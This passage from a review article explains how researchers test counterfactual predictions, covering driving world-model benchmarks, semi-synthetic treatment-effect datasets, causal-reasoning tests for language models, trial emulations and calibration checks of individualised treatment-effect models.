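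Each case lasts 2.5 seconds. The first 1.5 seconds are the history, which is the same in every run, and the model has to predict the final second. The team ran each case three times:

- Recorded drive: the car follows its original path and an event occurs, such as another car pulling out of a side street.
- True counterfactual: the same event occurs, but the car speeds up, slows down or stops.
- Event-free drive: the car changes its speed in the same way, but the other vehicle never makes its move.

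The true counterfactual and the event-free drive are used only for scoring and are never given to the model. The benchmark has 186 cases from 72 starting positions in three simulated towns. In 60 cases a car emerges from a side street, in 45 the vehicle ahead cuts in, and in 81 it brakes.

The main score measures whether the predicted video contains the event. An image-recognition program turns each frame into a list of numbers, and s(V, W) is the average similarity between the frames of videos V and W. If P is the true counterfactual and U is the event-free drive, the recovered fraction of a predicted video V is:

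Δ(V) = s(V, P) − s(V, U)

Rec(V) = [Δ(V) − Δ(U)] / [Δ(P) − Δ(U)]

The score is 1 for a video identical to the true counterfactual (P), 0 for one identical to the event-free drive (U), and 0.5 for one equally similar to both. Suppose the similarity between P and U is 0.90, and let Δ be a video's similarity to P minus its similarity to U. Each video has a similarity of 1 to itself, so Δ(P) = 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 and Δ(U) = 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. A prediction with a similarity of 0.80 to P and 0.84 to U has Δ = −0.04, so its score is (−0.04 + 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.30.

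Zhang and colleagues tested Vista and a second model, DrivingWorld, which generates video differently. They also built a method that gives each model the rest of the recorded drive. The first four rows of the table use the image program DINOv2, and the last row uses another, CLIP.

| Recovered fraction | Vista, direct | Vista, with the recording | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with the recording |
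|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| All cases, scored with CLIP | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Overall, the direct predictions recovered between 0.24 and 0.38 of the event, so they looked more like a drive in which nothing had happened. With the recording, the figure rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The side-street cases are the clearest test, because the other car's move first becomes visible after the history ends. The braking cases are the least clear, because if the car speeds up, the vehicle ahead looks larger whether or not that vehicle brakes.

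### Why the direct predictions missed the event

The models received the history and the new path, but not what the camera recorded afterward. Nothing in the first 1.5 seconds shows whether the car waiting in the side street is about to pull out. If one in five cars waiting like this would pull out within the next second, a perfect model of traffic would show the car doing so in a fifth of its videos, which would correctly answer the interventional question. But in the recording, this car did pull out, so it should do so in every video meant to show the same drive under a different action.

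More training would not fix this, because the model's input doesn't include the rest of the recorded drive, F. The direct prediction is a sample from p(Y | H, a′), where Y is the video, H the history and a′ the new action. The counterfactual is a sample from p(Y under a′ | H, F). According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a model that skips abduction is doing ordinary video generation, even if its developers describe it in causal terms.

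Zhang and colleagues' method follows the three steps of abduction, action and prediction without retraining either model. Software estimates the distance to everything in the recorded video and turns the video into coloured points in three-dimensional space. It then moves the camera to where it would have been on the new path. The world model fills in whatever the recording didn't show, such as the road behind a bus, and the software pastes the recorded pixels back on top.

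Those pixels account for nearly all of the improvement. When the team only pasted them over the direct prediction, the recovered fraction was already 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld. Further processing by the world models made the pictures cleaner but hardly changed the score. When DrivingWorld processed the whole picture, its score fell to 0.52 until the software restored the pixels. The experiment therefore shows that the missing recording caused much of the failure, but it doesn't show that either model can reason about a recorded drive when given the recording.

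Another check showed that the recovered fraction reflects whether a car pulls out, but barely whether it is the right car in the right street. The team pasted in pixels from a different case with the same kind of event and the same change of speed. The recovered fraction was still 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for the correct pixels in the same simplified version of the method. LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, did detect the substitution. The LPIPS distance from the true counterfactual rose from 0.225 to 0.564 for Vista and from 0.261 to 0.556 for DrivingWorld. Results on this benchmark should therefore include both measures.

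The biggest limitation is that the other road users follow fixed scripts and cannot react to the car. Zhang and colleagues defend this for predictions of about one second, because drivers take roughly that long to notice something and respond. Over a longer period, the simulation would give wrong answers. For instance, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down would keep walking. Zhang and colleagues say that applications such as deciding who was liable for a crash would need simulated road users who react.

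The alternative actions are also simple. The car always stays on its original path, and a "full stop" halts it instantly, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can account for braking distances or steering. The computer graphics differed from both models' training data, which may have lowered their scores, but even perfect graphics would not have shown that a waiting car was about to move.

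### Thirteen actions from the same moment

*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) also uses CARLA but runs the alternative actions in closed loop, meaning that the simulator works out each moment from the one before and traffic can respond to what the car does. An expert driving program with information a real car would lack drives each route. The researchers pick a moment just before the program makes a manoeuvre that matters for safety, and rerun the route with one of twelve other actions: accelerating, braking, steering left or steering right, each at three strengths. The action lasts 2.5 seconds, then the expert program takes over again.

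Khanzada and colleagues did not save the simulator's complete state at the chosen moment, so each run restarted from the beginning of the route with the same settings, and small differences in traffic could build up. Of 2,467 decision points, 1,751 had all thirteen runs, and only 649 of these passed the check that each run had applied the prescribed controls. Excluding points with missing data or poorly matched runs left 606. In the test data, 94.6% of the repeated runs matched the original closely enough, short of the 98% target. The researchers therefore describe the runs as matched rather than as exact counterfactuals.

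The models in this study received the history and a proposed action, and predicted the next 2.5 seconds. They did not receive the outcome of the expert's action, so the study tests interventional predictions for a specific moment, not abduction. The best model at predicting the car's path was off by 2.2 metres on average, compared with 4.2 metres for a model given only the history and 4.9 metres for one given only the action.

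Predictions of the time to collision were much worse. Every model's error for this outcome was about 1.10 on the scale the team used to compare six outcomes, while the best models averaged about 0.50 over all six. The models also made the actions look too similar. At the typical decision point, the path model's predictions for the thirteen actions were only 65% as spread out as the real outcomes. This is a serious fault in a model used to compare actions, because the model can predict each outcome fairly well and still understate how much difference braking would have made.

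The predictions improved the choice of action by the team's own measure, which combined distance from other road users, progress and comfort. The model picked the best of the thirteen actions at 39% of the test points, while the expert's action was the best at 13%. But the model's choices brought the car an average of 3.3 centimetres closer to other road users, which broke a condition the team had set in advance. The team had not repeated any action to measure how much the simulator varies by itself, so we can't tell whether 3.3 centimetres matters.

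The researchers then added a safety margin of 7.5 metres, large enough to cover the model's worst overestimates of distance at about 95% of decision points. With this margin, the system rejected every alternative action at all 88 points where they tried it. The model was accurate enough to rank actions but not to establish that any alternative was safe.

These models also had the advantage of learning from the results of all thirteen actions at each of 431 decision points. Ordinary driving records contain only the result of the action taken.

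### Real patients with generated outcomes

Researchers in medicine usually simulate less. They create semi-synthetic data by keeping real patients' recorded characteristics and using formulas to generate each patient's outcome with and without treatment, so the true effect is known. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) gives another reason to use such data. Assumptions such as the absence of unmeasured confounding are generally untestable in real data, but researchers who generate the treatments and outcomes can make sure these assumptions hold.

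The best-known example uses the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomized trial of help for premature babies with low birth weight. To imitate the bias in ordinary records, the benchmark's creator removed the treated children whose mothers were not white. This left 139 treated and 608 untreated children, with 25 recorded characteristics each. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) sets out the formulas for the average outcomes in the most popular version:

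- Without treatment: exp((x + A)β)
- With treatment: xβ − ω

Here x is the child's characteristics, β is a set of random weights, A is a fixed offset, and ω is chosen to make the average effect on treated children equal 4. A simple example leaves out the offset and has equal numbers of treated children with scores (xβ) of 0, 1 and 2.

| Score | Without treatment | With treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
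| 0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The outcome with treatment rises in a straight line, while the outcome without it follows a curve. This suits a method that fits separate models to the treated and untreated children, because the 139 treated children may be enough to learn a straight line and the 608 untreated children are available to learn the curve. Methods that model the effect directly, in the hope that it is simpler than the outcomes, gain nothing here because the effect is as curved as the untreated outcome. If the treatment added 4 to everyone's outcome, the effect would be the same for every child and the direct methods would have the advantage.

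A high score on IHDP may therefore mean only that a method suits these formulas. Real treatments could resemble either case, and *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* points out that nobody designed the formulas to imitate a particular realistic response.

Method rankings change from one test to another. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2023), fitting separate models was among the best methods on IHDP when the researchers measured error against the true effects, and causal forests did less well. Causal forests ranked higher on a substitute score that does not require the true effects. On real datasets, where only the substitute score was available, causal forests came first on one and a different method did on another.

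*Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* (2026) reports a similar result for methods of choosing which patients to add to a trial. On IHDP, the best method chose patients whose data would reduce uncertainty about the outcomes. On ACTG-175, a benchmark with 12 characteristics per patient, that method came third, and the best method chose patients whose data would reduce uncertainty about the treatment's effect.

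Such studies can use many datasets with less variety than their number suggests. *B-SLIM* (2026) uses the standard set of 100 IHDP datasets, which all contain the same 747 children and treatment assignments and differ only in the generated outcomes. *TabPFN* (2025) uses 6,000 datasets from 24 sets of formulas, again based on the IHDP children's characteristics. The collection originally included another type of random error in the outcomes, but researchers dropped it after finding inconsistencies in it, which shows that even the supposedly known answers can contain mistakes.

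A more serious limitation is that the IHDP outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics and chance, so the benchmark cannot show whether a hidden confounder would mislead a method. A tester could create one by hiding a characteristic that affects both treatment and outcome, but would have to choose its strength, and nobody knows how strong hidden confounders are in real records.

### Language models and computed answers

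If a question for a language model includes the whole causal model, the tester can calculate the correct answer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this with short computer programs. One program takes a number x and draws a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is more than 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and x × r otherwise. The language model might be told that a run with x = 10 returned −4, then asked what that run would have returned with x = 20.

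The model has to work backwards to find that r was 6, and then forwards to get 20 × 6 = 120. In the easier version of the question, the tester reveals r and the model only has to run the program. Strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were 25% to 40% less accurate when r was hidden. Some questions have several correct answers because more than one value of r fits the recorded result. On the simplest programs, o4-mini gave all the correct answers 76% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 61% of the time. With three hidden numbers, the figures were 42% and 59%.

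The models' written reasoning showed that abduction was the usual problem. Some responses tried every possible value of r, and others assumed one, such as r = 3. Training a small model on such programs, with a reward for correct answers, raised its score from 14% to 68% on the simplest ones and also improved its results on word problems with a hidden quantity. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do.

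*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.5, on causal models written as code with up to ten variables. GPT-5.5 answered 45% of questions correctly when the variables had nonsense names and 61% when the names were medical terms. These figures combine interventional and counterfactual questions. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every variable right, so the figures would be higher if it had to get only one outcome right.

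This test is too lenient for medical use in one respect, though. If several hidden circumstances fit what happened, Astorga and colleagues accept any outcome consistent with one of them, while Vashishtha and colleagues give full marks only for listing every such outcome. A doctor would need to know them all. If the evidence about a patient who died fits both "she would have lived on the other drug" and "she would have died anyway", a model that confidently gives only one misleads the doctor.

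Scores on yes-or-no tests are harder to interpret. CLadder, a widely used program released in 2023, generates questions from known causal models, and recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on it. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that a random forest, a simple statistical model with no understanding of language, scored 87% after learning from superficial features of the questions. A model can answer many questions about average effects, for example, by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease".

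Clarke and colleagues then deleted the information needed to work out the answers. When they removed the description of what causes what and other background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

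The team concludes that the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. The deletions show that a high score is possible without reasoning. They do not prove that the models never reason, since a model could calculate an answer when it has the numbers and guess from patterns when it does not.

On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. This result is also hard to interpret. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have kept the models from working through the problem. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench, so CounterBench's questions seem to contain superficial patterns too.

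Models can also score higher when questions cover familiar subjects. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions with placeholders, without changing the causal model. The average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2% on interventional questions and from 56.0% to 53.4% on counterfactual ones. The counterfactual drop is small partly because the models were already close to guessing. On questions about vaccines, accuracy fell by 21 points. A model that answers from general medical knowledge may do well on typical patients but badly on the unusual patient whose case prompted the question.

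Open-ended tests avoid the yes-or-no format but have no computed answer to check responses against. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) graded written answers to what-if questions on their causal structure and how much they covered. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1. An answer could do well on both criteria and still describe something that would not have happened.

Most of the tests with computed answers are easier than real cases because the question supplies the causal rules. A model that always answered them correctly would have shown that it can calculate the consequences of given rules, but it could still be wrong about how a drug affects the body.

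### What carries over to real cases

A failure in a simulator is strong evidence against a model if the cause of the failure would also be present in real use. Direct predictions from Vista leave out the rest of a recording whether it is real or simulated, so they should miss real events too. A failure caused by unfamiliar graphics or a one-word answer format is weaker evidence, because the cause may be absent in real use.

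Success in a simulator is harder to generalize to the real world than failure, because the simulator may leave out whatever makes the real problem difficult. Claims about individuals have a further problem, because a simulator can supply the missing outcome only if somebody chooses the rule that connects a case's two outcomes.

The mild and drastic models both fit the 60% and 50% trial, so a programmer could build a simulated hospital on each. A program that predicts that every treated patient who died would also have died without treatment would always be right in the first hospital and always wrong in the second.

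In driving, physics and geometry determine more of a simulator's rules than they do in medicine. A parked lorry has the same shape whether the camera is at the junction or two metres short of it, so success at predicting what a simulated camera would have seen is more likely to carry over to the real world than success at predicting whether a simulated patient would have lived. Predicting how another driver would have reacted is closer to the medical case, because the programmer has to invent the reaction.

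## Comparison with randomized trials

A randomized trial avoids confounding because it assigns treatments by chance. Researchers can use a trial to check a learned model in three ways, which support different claims.

| Use of the trial | What researchers compare | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | The effect the model predicts and the effect the trial found | The model is right about the treatment's average effect in a population like the trial's |
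| Predicted benefit | The trial's arms, within groups of patients who have similar predictions | The model can distinguish patients who benefit more from those who benefit less |
| Guided care | Patients treated with the model's advice and patients treated without it | Following the advice improves outcomes |

No row covers a claim about one particular patient, because each patient in an ordinary trial still receives only one of the treatments.

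### Repeating trials with health records

Models that learn from ordinary records usually depend on the assumption that the records include every confounder. Researchers cannot check this assumption directly, but they can compare the results of analyses that rely on it with the results of randomized trials. In a target trial emulation, analysts apply a trial's protocol to health records. They select patients who would have qualified, start follow-up when each patient begins one of the treatments, adjust for recorded differences between the groups and compare the outcomes.

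The starting point matters a great deal. Suppose a study counts everyone who ever began a treatment as treated from the day of diagnosis. These patients must have lived long enough to begin, so even a useless treatment seems to prolong life. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, describe a Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation agreed with the trial that timing made little difference to mortality, while conventional analyses with errors of this kind reversed the association. (This group did not write the ventilator study.)

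RCT-DUPLICATE, the best-known emulation programme, published results in 2023 for 32 trials it had emulated using three American databases, mostly of insurance claims. The team chose trials whose treatments and outcomes the claims could capture, and registered every protocol before the analysis. The emulated effects had a correlation of 0.82 with the trials' effects, where 1 is a perfect linear match, and 66% fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. Among the 16 trials that the team could emulate most closely, the correlation was 0.93.

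Wang and colleagues reviewed 49 studies published up to October 2025, which contained 106 pairs of an emulation and a trial. The correlation between emulation and trial results was only 0.58 in this more varied collection, but 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely followed the trial's design. The last column of the table covers the 44 pairs left after subtracting those 62.

| Kind of agreement | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations | Other 44 pairs |
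|---|---|---|---|
| Chance could explain the difference | 79% | 87% | 68% |
| The emulation's estimate is within the trial's interval | 69% | 79% | 55% |
| Both reach the same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% | 39% |

The measure in the first row is lenient because it can count two results as agreeing even when a doctor would draw opposite conclusions from them. Suppose a trial finds that a drug cuts the death rate by 20% (95% interval 3% to 34%), while an emulation of similar precision finds that the drug raises it by 5%. The difference is just small enough for chance to explain, so the pair counts as agreeing.

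The analysts could also have known the trials' results in advance, since all the emulations came after the trials had reported. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. The review cites an earlier comparison of 16 pairs in which the study of routine records came first. Those studies overestimated the treatments' effects on mortality, with a ratio of 1.31 between their results and the trials'. They were not designed as emulations, so weaker designs may have contributed to their worse performance, along with the lack of a known answer. But there is also no known answer when a model is used to predict the effect of an untested treatment.

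### Why emulations and trials disagreed

Heyard and colleagues, in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, analysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. Three features of the trials accounted for much of the disagreement:

- Treatment started in hospital, where insurance claims do not record it.
- Patients had to stop a drug they were already taking. The trial then measured the effect of starting one drug and stopping another, but patients in ordinary care seldom make that switch.
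- The drug took a long time to work. Patients in ordinary care often take a drug for a shorter time than trial participants, so its full effect may not appear in the records.

In the larger review, delayed effects were again associated with worse agreement, but a statistical model that combined them with hospital treatment and the balance of men and women explained only about 10% of the variation between pairs. Differences between populations caused some clear failures. Two emulations of trials in which 66% of participants were men used records from American military veterans, 98.8% of whom were men. In both cases, the emulation's results differed from the trial's by more than chance could explain.

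On average, the emulated ratios were 3% lower than the trials' ratios, but this average combines errors in opposite directions. The ratios were 24% lower for blood clots in the veins and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes, so the 3% figure understates the error for both.

The source of the records can matter even when the protocol is the same. In *Oncology trial emulation using real world electronic health record data* (2025), the CARE initiative emulated KEYNOTE-189, a trial that added the drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy for lung cancer. The result resembled the trial's in one set of health records but not in another. Weberpals, Schneeweiss and Kehl (2026) describe a larger cancer programme, now under way, in *Emulating comparative oncology trials with real-world evidence studies (ENCORE)*. The programme will emulate 12 trials in four databases, with criteria for agreement fixed in advance.

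These results moderately support using models to estimate average drug effects from well-recorded care. They are much less informative about the sepsis treatment policies described earlier, because 99 of the 106 pairs concerned drugs and only two came from intensive care. A typical emulation also compares two treatments that are each chosen once, whereas a sepsis policy chooses again every few hours.

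### HealthFormer and 41 published effects

A trial can also test the average effect that a particular model predicts. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) does this with HealthFormer, a model trained on measurements from more than 15,000 people. HealthFormer represents each person as a sequence of entries, such as blood tests, sleep, diet and medication, and predicts later entries from earlier ones.

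For each published effect, the team created simulated patients with the same average age, blood pressure and other characteristics as the trial's participants. It then added an entry for the treatment and used HealthFormer to predict the outcome. The model predicted the right direction in all 41 comparisons, and its average prediction was within the published 95% interval in 30 of them.

| Treatment and outcome | Predicted change | Published change (95% interval) |
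|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% (17.5 to 19.7) |
| Atorvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 25.1% | 37% (35.5 to 38.5) |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% (43 to 49) |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 8.3% | 14.9% (13.8 to 16.0) |
| Losartan, systolic blood pressure | 15.0% | 17.4% (16.7 to 17.9) |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% (1.5 to 3.3) |

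Predicting the direction of the effects was fairly easy, because most of the treatments are established and have well-known effects. A model that had learned only that treated patients tend to improve might do nearly as well. A drug that had failed in its trial would have been a harder test.

The count of 30 depends partly on how precise each trial was. The losartan prediction missed by about a seventh but counts as a failure because the published interval is narrow. For a combination of empagliflozin and losartan, HealthFormer predicted a 15.0% change when the published figure was 10.8%, but this counts as a success because the interval extended to 15.1%.

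The errors for the two statins matter most for choosing between treatments. Rosuvastatin lowered cholesterol by 9 percentage points more than atorvastatin in the trial, but the model predicted almost the same change for both, though it ranked them correctly in a separate twelve-month simulation. Lutsker and colleagues think the model underestimated large effects because these were rare in the training data and because the statin entries did not distinguish high-intensity from moderate treatment.

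All these figures are changes from the starting value. A figure for the treated arm alone includes any improvement patients would have had without the drug, which a trial removes by subtracting the control arm's change. Matching that figure is therefore weaker evidence than matching the difference between the arms.

### Comparing the arms within groups

A model can predict the average effect correctly and still be wrong about who benefits. Suppose a treatment lowers everyone's risk of death by 10 percentage points. A model that predicts a 20-point reduction for half of the patients and none for the second half has the right average, but a doctor who followed it would withhold a useful treatment from the second half.

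Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects*, define a stricter standard, called moderate calibration. Among all the patients for whom the model predicts an effect of a given size, the average effect must be that size. The usual check has four steps:

1. Take a trial that played no part in building the model, and predict each participant's benefit from information recorded before treatment.
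2. Sort the participants into groups by predicted benefit, such as quarters.
3. Within each group, subtract the average outcome in one arm from the average outcome in the other.
4. Plot the observed benefits against the predicted ones and fit a straight line.

The comparison in step 3 is fair because treatment was random within each group too. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* explains that the line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope near 0 means patients with high predictions benefit no more than the others, and a negative slope means the model ranks them in the wrong order.

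Each group is small, so its estimated treatment effect is imprecise. Suppose a trial has 500 patients per arm, and 30% die without the treatment and 20% die with it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/500 + 0.2 × 0.8/500) = 0.027, so the 95% margin is about 5 percentage points either way. The table shows how the margin widens when analysts divide the same trial into groups with similar risks.

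| Estimate | Patients per arm | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the whole trial | 500 | ±5 points |
| Effect in one quarter | 125 | ±11 points |
| Effect in one tenth | 50 | ±17 points |
| Difference between the effects in two quarters | 125 in each quarter | ±15 points |

If the treatment lowers the risk by 15 points in the top quarter and 5 points in the bottom quarter, the 10-point difference matters to patients but is smaller than its 15-point margin of error. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 4,500 patients per arm, nine times as many. Most trials are only large enough to measure the average effect.

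Some methods avoid dividing the trial into groups. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* pairs treated patients with untreated ones and fits a smooth curve through the differences in their outcomes. This makes better use of the data, but the two members of a pair are still different people.

### Tests of predicted benefit in new patients

The largest of these tests had discouraging results. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) tried 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. They trained each method on two thirds of a trial and tested it on the remaining third, and also trained on one trial and tested on the other.

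In the training data, patients did worse with aspirin when a model predicted harm and better when it predicted benefit. This pattern did not hold in the test data for any of the 17 methods. Differences between populations cannot explain this, because the methods also failed when the training and test data came from a random split of a single trial.

The methods may have fitted chance patterns rather than real differences, or aspirin's effect may hardly vary between stroke patients, leaving little for any method to find. Either way, the usual signs of quality were misleading. Many of the models gave a similar spread of predicted effects in the training and test data, and the checks on their predictions of patients' outcomes looked sound.

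A study of oxygen targets for patients on ventilators had a better result. Earlier trials had found no overall difference between lower and higher targets for blood oxygen. Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, built a model from 1,682 patients in the PILOT trial and tested it on 965 patients from another, ICU-ROX. Patients in ICU-ROX were more likely to survive if they had been randomly assigned the target that the model predicted would be better for them.

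*Individualised oxygen targets in mechanically ventilated patients using machine learning* reports individual predictions ranging from a 27.2-percentage-point reduction in 28-day mortality with the lower target to a 34.4-point increase. The predictions tended to favour the lower target for patients with brain injuries and the higher target for patients with sepsis. A trial of 965 patients can show that such a ranking is partly correct, but it is far too small to confirm a 34-point effect in the few patients at the extreme.

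*Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* (Skrifvars and Aneman, 2025) discusses a later trial, UK-ROX, which found that giving less oxygen did not help on average. This does not settle the matter, because the same average could occur if the oxygen target made no difference to anyone or if it helped some patients and harmed others. The data could provide a larger test of the model if analysts compared the trial arms within groups of patients with similar predicted benefit.

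### A correct ranking that did not help patients

Schefft, Stuke and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, asked whether a model's predictions would improve decisions. They trained the model on 923 people from two trials and applied it unchanged to three other trials. The outcome was improvement on a depression scale from 0 to 27.

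| Test trial | People | Slope (95% interval) | Benefit in top quarter minus benefit in bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited 2019–2021 | 364 | 1.45 (−0.47 to 3.38) | 4.37 points (0.10 to 8.64) |
| Recruited 2012 | 170 | 0.64 (−1.12 to 2.40) | 2.34 points (−2.23 to 6.91) |
| Recruited 2021–2023, with a sham program as control | 132 | 1.04 (−0.99 to 3.07) | 1.19 points (−2.51 to 4.89) |

The slope was positive in all three trials, which suggests that the model ranks people in roughly the right order, but every interval for the slope includes zero, so no single trial establishes this. The severity of depression at the start influenced predicted benefit the most, with each extra point of severity adding 0.16 points.

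Using the model to ration therapy would have harmed patients. Across the samples, even people in the bottom quarter improved by 1.2 to 8.5 points more with therapy than without it. If a clinic had refused therapy to that quarter, the average result for all patients would have been 0.25 to 2.01 points worse than if it had treated everyone. A model that correctly ranks patients by benefit is useful for deciding whom to treat only if some of them gain almost nothing from treatment or do better without it.

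### HealthFormer in a nutrition trial

Lutsker and colleagues also tested HealthFormer's predictions for individual people on a trial called PNP3, which was not in its training data. The 200 participants followed personalised diets for six months while wearing glucose sensors and recording what they ate. HealthFormer predicted how ten measurements, such as body mass index and blood pressure, would change in each person.

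With all the available data, the correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.78 for diastolic blood pressure and 0.63 for body mass index. For nine of the ten measurements, the predictions were closer to the actual change than an assumption of no change was.

Much of this accuracy came from information recorded during the trial, including clinical measurements taken partway through. For the six measurements with the most data, the average correlation was 0.64 with this information and 0.39 without it. Only the lower figure is relevant to choosing a diet, because people have to choose before the diet begins. At a correlation of 0.39, the predictions account for about 15% of the variation between people.

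A model could reach a correlation of 0.39 without having learned anything about diets. People with an unusually high reading tend to have a lower one next time, because part of the first reading was a temporary fluctuation. If two readings six months apart have a correlation of ρ and the same spread, a rule that predicts a fall after high readings and a rise after low ones has a correlation of √((1 − ρ)/2) with the actual change. For ρ = 0.7, this is 0.39. HealthFormer may have learned more than this rule, but comparing it with a prediction of "no change" cannot show that it did.

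The test also compared each person's predicted change with their actual change under the diet they followed, so it measured the accuracy of the forecast rather than the benefit of the diet. The same person might have improved just as much on another diet. Lutsker and colleagues state that HealthFormer is not a counterfactual or causal engine. They say researchers would need a person's outcomes under several treatments to estimate how that person would respond to alternatives.

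### Trials of care guided by a model

Researchers can test whether a model's advice helps patients by randomly assigning some of them to care that uses the advice and the rest to usual care. Such a trial covers everything that happens in practice, including whether doctors follow the recommendations. It would also reveal the harm caused by the radiotherapy model described earlier, whose measured accuracy rose while it harmed patients. In that example, 60% of patients would survive with usual care and 45% with care guided by the model.

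Such a trial may need to be very large, because the advice can affect outcomes only when it changes the treatment. Suppose it changes the treatment of one patient in five and cuts mortality among those patients from 30% to 20%. Overall mortality then falls only from 30% to 28%, and a trial needs about 8,100 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If researchers instead enrol only patients for whom the model and the doctor disagree, 290 per arm are enough, although finding them requires screening about 2,900 patients. In this design, the doctor has to choose a treatment before seeing the advice.

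Doctors may also apply what they learn from the model's advice to patients in the comparison group, which makes the model look less useful than it is. Randomizing whole hospitals instead of individual patients avoids this but requires more patients, because people treated in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

The choice of endpoint affects what a trial can show. Schefft and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which adding AI feedback to internet therapy led people to use the therapy more, but their symptoms fell about as much as with the standard version. If the trial had measured only use, the feedback would have looked like a clear success.

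A finished randomized trial can suggest how a trial of model-guided care might turn out. When patients are randomly assigned to one of two treatments, about half receive the one the model would have recommended, and analysts can compare them with the other half. The review *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* reports, on this kind of evidence, that individual oxygen targets could have reduced mortality by 6.4 percentage points in the trials that Buell and colleagues used. That is a reason to run a new trial, but it does not show what would happen on a ward where doctors can ignore the model's advice.

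The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Machine learning to personalise oxygen therapy in the intensive care unit* (2026), a five-year programme with a budget of about $5 million, is continuing work on this question. Its team includes several of the researchers behind the oxygen model. For medical world models, Fan and colleagues call for prospective studies at several hospitals with endpoints that matter to patients. The AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier, would need the same kind of test.

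Even a successful trial supports the decision rule as a whole, not the counterfactual prediction behind each recommendation. Suppose a model switches 400 of every 1,000 patients from drug A to drug B, predicting that each of the 400 would die on A and live on B. In the trial, the number of survivors per 1,000 rises from 700 to 740. The switch therefore saved 40 more patients than it killed, but it may have saved 40 and killed none, or saved 220 and killed 180. The prediction is correct for at most 220 of the 400 patients, and possibly for only 40, even though the hospital was right to adopt the rule.

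### Crossover and single-patient trials

In a crossover trial, each participant receives both treatments at different times, in random order. This is the closest researchers can come to seeing both of a patient's potential outcomes, but the comparison is imperfect because the patient's condition may change between treatments.

Where a crossover trial is possible, it can answer questions that an ordinary trial leaves open. For example, the mild and drastic models described earlier both predict success for 60% of patients with a treatment and 50% without it. But in the mild model no patients do well only without the treatment, while in the drastic model 40% do. If success meant a month without a seizure instead of survival, and each patient responded the same way every time, a crossover trial would show which model is right.

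Patients vary from month to month, so one period on each treatment is not enough to measure how much a drug's effect differs between people. Suppose the difference between each participant's blood pressure on a drug and on a placebo has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and the difference between two periods on the same placebo has a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. After removing the month-to-month variation, the drug's effect has a standard deviation of only √(10² − 8²) = 6 mmHg. Researchers can make this correction only if participants repeat at least one of the treatments.

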